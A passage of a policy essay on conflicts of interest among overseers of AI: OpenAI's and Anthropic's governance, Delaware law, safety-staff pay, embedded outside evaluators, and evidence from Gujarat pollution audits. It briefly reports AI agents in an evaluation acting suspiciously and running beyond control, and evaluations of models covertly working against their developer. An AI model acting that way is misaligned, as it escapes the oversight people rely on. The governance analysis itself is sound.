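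She can override 60 rankings and still finish on time, since 60 overrides take 12 hours and the other 240 reviews take eight. One more override would cost her the bonus. If the tool has ranked 90 applicants wrongly, she has a financial reason to leave 30 of the errors uncorrected. She also has a reputational reason, because overriding 30 per cent of the rankings would suggest that she had recommended a bad product.

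A role test could bar people from supervising a system they chose. It would exclude her from all 300 reviews, whatever her bonus. The GDPR similarly bars data protection officers from deciding how an organisation processes data and then reviewing that processing. Local Law 144 would also disqualify her as the tool's bias auditor, because she has been involved in using it. But a test based on who chose the tool would clear a colleague who earned the same bonus and had no part in the purchase. The drafter would need a second role test for people whose pay depends on how quickly they finish.

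An effect test works less well in her case. Under the $10,000 threshold from the earlier examples, she could review every ranking, because a full year of bonuses comes to only $6,000. Under a test with no minimum amount, as in US federal law, none of the first 60 overrides would cause her a direct loss, but the 61st would lose her $500. If that test were applied one decision at a time, she could continue until the bonus was at risk and would then have to stand aside. Comparing a careful month with a careless one would make more sense, but that would be an assessment of her pay scheme, which is the same for every applicant. Neither version would cover the damage to her reputation.

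The role test fits this case better, but it could let more errors through. A small company may have only one person who knows how to hire, and it might have to replace her with someone less experienced. Extending such rules to every worker who supervises AI would also be a large burden, since almost any employee has some reason to please the boss who bought the system.

The company could fix much of the problem without removing her. It could add the $6,000 to her salary and stop paying for speed, which would remove that interest much as selling shares does. Decision 768/2008, a template for rules on certifiers in EU product law, forbids paying assessors according to how many assessments they carry out or what they find. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to people who supervise high-risk AI systems, and employers could follow it without investigating anyone's private finances.

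Her past choice of the tool can't be undone in the same way, so a colleague who took no part in the purchase should check some of her work. Reading 30 randomly chosen applications a month, at 12 minutes each, would take six hours. If she had left 30 errors among the 300 rankings, the colleague's sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one.

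## Board members, trustees and safety staff inside AI companies

The hiring manager stood to lose a $500 bonus by doing her job carefully. People who oversee AI inside the company that develops it can have far more to lose, because developers usually pay their staff partly in shares. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 5 per cent, he would lose $1.5 billion on paper, and a safety engineer with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000.

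Shareholders have a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose releasing a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that bankrupted the developer, and would otherwise raise the developer's value by 5 per cent. On average, shareholders would gain about 4 per cent from the release. If the accident would also cause harm to the public worth 50 times the company's value, the expected public harm would be half the company's value, and none of it would reduce the shareholders' gain.

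Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic also face a conflict of obligation, even if they own no shares. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must normally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

### OpenAI's 2019 rule

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) said that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

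The first limit is a role test for the board as a whole. The second combines the two tests, because a director with a stake must stand aside, but only from certain kinds of decisions. Nobody has to estimate how much she would gain. The board keeps the expertise of directors with stakes but leaves the most sensitive votes to directors without them.

OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would decide which votes involved a conflict, and its only example was payouts. The release of a model could easily be another, since investors may want early sales when the mission calls for more testing. Directors with stakes would have missed most of the important votes if the rule was read broadly, but little besides votes on payouts if it was read narrowly.

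The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have stakes. Suppose three did, and all three wanted to release a model. If the release counted as a conflict, the other five would decide, and three of them would have to agree. But if all eight first voted on whether there was a conflict, the three would need only two of the other five to join them in declaring that there was none, and the same five people could then approve the release. The directors without stakes should have decided alone whether there was a conflict.

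The rule also covered stakes in the company but apparently not ties through another organisation. Reid Hoffman was a director while his charitable foundation was an investor. If he had no personal stake, the announced wording seems to have left him free to vote on payouts to his foundation. US federal law would bar an official from taking part in a similar decision if the official was a director of such a foundation.

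A voting rule also could not restrain people outside the boardroom. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes his return to Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and to a workforce the company could not replace. Both had a financial interest in the company and got their way without needing a vote on the board.

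### What replaced it in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan because they supervise charities, and they agreed not to object in return for a set of undertakings. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

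- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be one of its directors.
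- Most of the company's directors must be independent, which means that they are not employees or managers and that the company's board thinks no relationship or interest could compromise their judgement.
- People who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it does not limit how many directors may own shares or require those who do to abstain from any vote. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy.

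The main safeguard is therefore a rule about directors' reasons, not a role test or an effect test. The memorandum does not stop a director with $1 billion of shares from voting on a release, provided she ignores its effect on their value. The experiments on auditors and paid volunteers suggest that people cannot reliably set such interests aside, and outsiders could not tell whether she had.

The rule still has some practical value. A director who votes to delay a profitable model can tell investors that the company's charter did not allow her to consider their losses, which ordinary benefit-corporation law would have required her to weigh. But OpenAI could have kept the 2019 voting rule as well, since a duty to consider only the mission does not require shareholders to take part in the vote.

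It is also still unclear who decides whether an issue counts as a safety matter. The duty applies only to "safety and security" issues, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. A launch date or a cut in the testing budget could be a safety matter or a business matter. If managers treat it as business, directors may consider profit and the committee may never hear about it. The independence rule is similarly weak because the company's board judges its own members. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain warned that the board might apply the rule too narrowly.

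Investors also gained some power over directors. According to the same statement, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove company directors, though other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of them in any 12 months. This gives a director who wants to keep her seat a reason to please investors. Investors are fairly unlikely to remove a director at present. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If the Foundation objected to a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to back it, so Microsoft could block it.

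### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, Altman, the chief executive, led it with other directors, according to Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team*. He was therefore reviewing the safety of products he was responsible for selling. The committee is now chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who has no seat on the company's board.

Most of his colleagues on the Foundation's board do have a seat on the company's board. OpenAI presents this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but it means the same people supervise the company as Foundation directors and run it as company directors. According to Inside Philanthropy, Adam D'Angelo, who serves on the committee, is the only remaining member of the board that dismissed Altman. He was also on both boards when OpenAI described the new structure.

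The attorneys general wanted at least one more director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the committee and is only an observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet the condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which called for two such directors, including Kolter. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter, which, read strictly, would require someone who was already a director in 2025 to leave the company's board.

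Christiano's appointment also shows how a role test can work across two jobs. He is remaining an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stand aside from all OpenAI matters and from every model evaluation. Because that includes evaluations of rivals' models, nobody has to estimate whether a bad result for a rival would help OpenAI. But the government loses an experienced evaluator for all its model evaluations.

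His other ties are harder to manage by recusal. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a training method that uses people's feedback on a model's answers, so he may have to judge safety work that builds on his own. The Foundation's announcement does not mention whether he kept any shares from those years. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess OpenAI's alignment and monitoring. METR also took part in the Hugging Face investigation that his spouse helped lead, so the committee would do well to decide in advance which of METR's findings he may handle.

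Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A strict rule against strong prior opinions might have excluded him. Excluding him would probably have been a mistake, because a committee that can halt releases needs some members who are willing to halt them.

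Whether the committee is independent in practice is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said it had met no pushback. It is hard to tell whether any of the committee's decisions hurt the business without knowing which models were delayed and for how long.

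Its members also have to protect an organisation whose wealth depends on the company. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 5 per cent fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation about $10 billion. The directors would not lose that money personally, but a conflict of interest does not require a personal financial stake. The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* had a conflict because the fines he imposed supported his village's budget, although he did not stand to gain from them himself.

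The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. The incentive may be weaker, because OpenAI measures the price at the end of the 15 years and a disaster in the third year could make the right to those shares worthless. However, the duty to consider only the mission does not clearly prevent directors from considering the Foundation's finances. A director could sincerely believe that another $10 billion for medical research would benefit humanity more than a month of extra testing.

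In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had accepted the California undertakings, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026). The defendants include the Foundation, but the two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, IBTimes UK, 2026). The court may therefore never have to decide whether directors kept shareholders' interests out of their safety decisions.

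### Anthropic's trustees and reviewers

Anthropic relies more on a role test. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023, can appoint some of the company's directors but cannot have a financial interest in the company. Under the original plan, they could appoint one director at first and a majority of the board within four years. The Trust appointed the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

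The former employee of company A could not become a trustee of a body like the Trust at A while she owned $400,000 of A's shares. Under OpenAI's independence rule, A's board could decide that her shares did not compromise her judgement. The Trust's approach is easier to check and gives less discretion to the people she would oversee.

But the bar applies to trustees and not to directors, who govern the company. A director the Trust appoints still has duties to shareholders and could own shares herself. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, but it makes the trustees' power depend on investors' tolerance. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* treats Anthropic's ability to keep to its mission as an open question.

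If Anthropic listed its shares on a stock market, as it was planning in November 2026, index funds might buy them, and a trustee with an ordinary pension could acquire a tiny financial interest without choosing to. The Trust would then need an exception for diversified funds like the one for US judges. Investors could also see from the daily share price how much a cautious decision had cost them. It is hard to predict whether they could then gather the majority needed to weaken the Trust. Small investors often do not vote, which would make a high threshold harder to reach, but a few large funds could make it easier.

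Anthropic uses a looser standard for outsiders who review its safety claims. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models, provides for external review of some of its risk reports. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it committed to choosing expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest. This standard allows small ties, which is sensible in a field with few experts, but someone has to decide which ties are major. An evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, like the one on METR's team, should count as having a major conflict, even if she owns no shares and has no contract with the company.

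### What Delaware law counts as a conflict

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware has a test for whether a director is disinterested. Section 144 of its General Corporation Law deals mainly with transactions in which a director or officer has a personal interest, such as buying chips from a firm that a director owns. Such a transaction is protected from certain legal challenges if the disinterested directors know the material facts and a majority of them approve it in good faith. Approval by disinterested shareholders or proof that the transaction was fair to the company can also protect it.

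In March 2025, Delaware amended the section to extend similar protection to deals with controlling shareholders and to define its terms. A disinterested director is one who is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, and there is no dollar threshold. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

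The amendment also made it harder to challenge directors of listed companies. If the board has found that a director is independent under stock exchange rules, courts presume that she is disinterested unless a challenger has substantial and specific facts to the contrary. If Anthropic and OpenAI went public, their boards could therefore have more influence over who counts as disinterested.

The most important part of the definition for AI safety is that a benefit to shareholders generally does not count as a material interest. If releasing a model would raise a company's value by 5 per cent, a director with $1 billion of shares would gain $50 million. She would have no conflict under this definition, because every other shareholder would gain in proportion.

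The exclusion fits the law's purpose, which is to stop directors from enriching themselves at the expense of the company and its other shareholders. A director with a large shareholding usually wants what the other shareholders want. Section 144 does not address the danger in AI safety, which is that directors and shareholders will profit together while the public bears the risk.

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations does not fill the gap. Under that law, owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances profit against the public purpose. The law also does not require a majority of directors to be independent. Not For Private Gain observed in 2025 that only shareholders can sue if a board grossly disregards the purpose. OpenAI's undertakings are better for the public in this respect, because the attorneys general can enforce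 them without owning shares.

### Paying safety staff without shares

Conflict-of-interest rules for board members do not cover the safety decisions that staff make every day. In late June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation that later got out of control. They advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. There is no evidence that money influenced them, but if it had, a rule about directors' votes would not have applied.

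One remedy is to pay the people who judge safety in cash, with no equity. OpenAI's advertised pay for its head of preparedness included equity on top of a salary. The closest example of cash-only pay is probably Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI for $1 a year, but few people can afford to work on those terms.

Suppose a developer gives each of its 20 safety reviewers $300,000 of shares a year. Replacing the shares with cash would cost $6 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Keeping the reviewers would be harder. If the shares tripled in value, a product engineer's $300,000 grant would be worth $900,000, while a reviewer would still have $300,000. Good reviewers might ask to move to the product side, and anyone planning such a move would have an interest in the company's future value while still reviewing.

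The company would also have to buy out the shares that reviewers already own, or let them sell, because a new pay scheme would otherwise leave the largest holdings untouched. Reviewers paid in cash would still depend on the company for their salaries, although a 5 per cent fall in its value would no longer cost them anything directly.

### Reporting lines and separate approval

A second remedy is to have safety staff report to someone who is not responsible for launching products. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date can use promotions and budgets to reward agreeable reviewers without asking them to change a finding. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends three separate functions: a named person who manages each risk, board-level oversight of senior managers' decisions, and an audit function that is isolated from peer pressure and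 can challenge those decisions.

OpenAI has adopted part of this design. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who are also responsible for its products, but the Foundation's committee can overrule those leaders. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If the committee depends on the company for information, it may learn of a problem only after the company's managers have decided how serious it is.

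Giving the committee its own staff would cost money and cause some delay. Ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, and they would need time to learn systems that their colleagues already understand. They would also need employees to speak to them freely. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the researchers wrote to the committee and others asking them to protect open discussion, although OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The outside assessors whom OpenAI announced in November may not solve this problem, since some have only limited access to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

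The third remedy is to have someone who did not build a system approve it. This keeps people from reviewing their own work, which neither cash pay nor a new reporting line would do. Anthropic had this kind of check when a METR employee tested part of its monitoring system from inside the company. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee provides it for major releases, though with much less direct contact with the code.

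The main drawback of separate approval is duplicated work. If an engineer could test her own safety filter in one week, and a colleague would need three because he had to understand it first, separate approval adds two weeks to each review. A company under pressure may then require it only for launches that look dangerous, and the person who decides that a launch is too minor for a second reviewer may well be the one who built it. Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued against exempting launches that seem safe when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. According to Courthouse News, she said that even for a version that was in no way unsafe, people need to know that the company is following its safety processes reliably.

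## Who selects, pays and gives access to outside overseers

Separate approval keeps people inside a company from checking their own work, but everyone involved still works for the developer. An outside evaluator works for someone else, but she can satisfy every rule about personal ties and still depend on the company she judges. Suppose she owns no AI shares, has never worked for a developer and has no relatives in the industry. Her employer, a small nonprofit, tests company A's models at A's invitation and can test them next year only if A invites it again. A ban on shareholders or former employees would not cover her, and an effect test would probably clear her too, because nobody could say how one finding of "unsafe" would change her salary.

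This is the basis of a third position, that rules about individuals fail to address the main conflict whenever the company under review chooses its reviewer, pays for the review or decides what the reviewer may see. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument about AI auditors. The strongest evidence comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

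Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in this study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The rules for auditors were already fairly strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

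*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly audits worked when factories paid for them. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some readings. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

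The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, had to accept four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool instead of from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
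- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, many only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6 per cent. The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

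Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement still appeared when the researchers compared the same firm's audits under each system. A firm had the same owners and investments in both kinds of audit, but it reported more honestly when the factory could neither choose it nor pay it. A conflict-of-interest rule about auditors' personal ties would have treated both kinds of audit alike.

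The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which mattered most, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own. They also argue that the changes support one another. A factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and even with repeat readings, a reputation for leniency would still win business if factories could choose their auditors. An AI company that only put its evaluators' fees into a central pool could not assume it would get the same results.

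### How far this applies to AI

Deciding whether a model is safe involves more judgement than a pollution reading, which an engineer can repeat at the same outlet with the same instrument. A second team could still rerun some of the safety tests on the same version of the model.

AI evaluators also write fewer reports, which makes random checks less effective. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked. An AI evaluator that writes three reports a year would have only a 49 per cent chance of having any of them checked. Checkers would have to repeat just over half of the evaluator's reports to raise that chance to 89 per cent.

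The most important difference may be that AI developers want people to believe the results. The regulator in Gujarat hardly used the audits, so a factory needed only a cheap document with acceptable numbers. AI developers have mostly invited evaluators without being legally required to, and according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), one aim of inviting outside experts is to foster trust in the company's own evaluations. An evaluator known to be lenient would do little to build that trust. This may help explain why METR could publish a review in May 2026 finding that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and still receive much better access to Anthropic five months later.

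That advantage could fade once the law requires audits, as Illinois will from 2028. A developer that needs an audit every year, whether or not anyone trusts the result, is in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat. It would have more reason to look for the cheapest and most agreeable auditor that legally qualifies.

### What dependence on access does

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it is a useful test of whether access alone can influence an evaluator. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. A note in the resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), says that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions.

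For example, METR let any company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its confidential information. METR was fairly slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they had that right in some other projects. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

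The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face raised a similar problem. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that some of their decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

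An evaluator who cares only about safety could reasonably soften a report slightly to secure access that might reveal a worse problem next year. But readers cannot tell how much the report was softened, and no rule about shares or salaries would help them find out.

METR also relies on "significant free tokens" from AI companies, but this dependence would be easier to end. Its donors could pay for the tokens, or METR could at least publish their value, as Transluce does with donations from developers' employees.

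### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators in a company lets them see more, but the company still controls their access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

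Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research followed on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, collected the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published.

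| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access or time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its own findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Less information than METR | Only what Anthropic approves |
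| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training based on rewards | One training run at first | Findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
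| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the evaluator far more freedom than OpenAI's four agreements do. METR can examine Anthropic's practices in general, whereas Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI than the one it got, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR and OpenAI still had to agree on the scope of a second METR assessment, which covered OpenAI's monitoring.

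Critics also objected to OpenAI's limits on evaluators' conversations with its staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's employees use. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team.

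OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This is a useful safeguard, but readers learn only that something is missing.

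Anthropic's terms have weaknesses too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Even narrowly defined redactions can remove the most informative evidence, as they largely did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

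Evaluators can also have a conflict of interest when the company they are reviewing decides whether to give them better terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio's current review of its work. Anthropic reasonably says that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. It could keep this trial period and remove much of the conflict by publishing the criteria for moving up a tier in advance, or by letting somebody else decide.

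The possibility of a sale to OpenAI may have given Goodfire a bigger incentive. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an evaluator's owners have a reason to please a potential buyer, just as an employee has a reason to please a potential employer.

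The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September provides a standard for comparing the two arrangements. Besides the bans on ownership and on pay that depends on findings, its signatories wanted:

- several evaluators at each company, free to explain how their conclusions differ;
- direct communication with the company's board;
- redactions that expire after a time;
- access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable work;
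- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

METR's access at Anthropic nearly meets the fourth condition but excludes model architecture. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that condition, but OpenAI partly meets the first by having brought in four organisations to look at different risks.

Even if both companies met every condition, they would still choose their own evaluators, because the letter leaves developers to select the "meaningfully independent" organisations they are asked to rely on. It does not include the random assignment used in Gujarat. Its conditions address evaluators' fear of losing money after a harsh report, but not the fear that they might not be invited back.

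According to Reuters, both companies have also discussed ways to protect their secrets, such as having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies have good reason to keep trade secrets from rivals, but an evaluator who can work at only one company depends on it more, and an engineer may be less frank about a problem while a colleague is listening.

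### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in early October, a week before Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had just dismissed from its safety teams, publicly gave their accounts of the dispute. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

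Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get IT to remove her access.

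OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they were given nothing in writing. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, but other employees have to decide whether to help an evaluator without knowing what kind of help could get them dismissed. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified.

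The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. A company could address this by listing in writing what staff may share, and by having someone outside management review the evidence before anyone who works with evaluators is dismissed. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do the review, since it can already overrule management on releases. The review might take a week or two, during which the company could suspend the person's access to confidential systems.

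### Who gains from a lenient verdict

There are several ways companies could stop choosing and paying their overseers. The simplest way to compare them is to ask who would benefit under each if the overseer were too lenient.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | Who gains from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, through a levy | Developers, if they control the fund |
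| Philanthropy | The developer, by granting access | Donors | The evaluator, through future access |
| Licensed verification organisation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The organisation, through repeat business |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, until it has to pay a claim |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | Officials who want to attract developers |
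| Body that inspects auditors | The body chooses its inspectors | Usually the industry or taxpayers | Auditors, if they have influence over the body |

A pooled fund is the option closest to the Gujarat system. Every developer would pay a levy, and the fund would assign an evaluator to each one, so an evaluator would no longer lose a client for writing a harsh report. Five developers paying $15 million each would raise $75 million a year, slightly more than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But if developers controlled the fund's board, they could cut the levy after a bad year or keep strict evaluators off the list of those eligible, so somebody else would have to set the levy and the list.

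Assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Suppose seven can do the work and two of them are lenient. A developer choosing for itself could always pick a lenient one, whereas a random draw would give it one only 29 per cent of the time. Evaluators would also have less reason to be lenient, because leniency would no longer bring them business. But if only one organisation can test for biological weapons risk, the fund has no one else to assign.

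An evaluator can operate on philanthropic funding without taking developers' money, as METR does. METR even refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But developers still decide which evaluators get access, and METR's own account shows that this matters. Donors can also hold stakes in developers, as some of Transluce's donors do.

Licensing has more political support than the other options. Gillian Hadfield, an early advocate, proposed that governments license private regulators and make developers pay for the oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations that report to federal overseers. A Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot, and their certificates would help companies in court. Supporters argue that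 private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes developers would typically still choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Gujarat is strong evidence for this objection. Its auditors were also licensed and the regulator could strike them off, yet nearly three in ten audits contained false readings. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. A state could keep licensing and fix this defect by assigning verifiers to developers.

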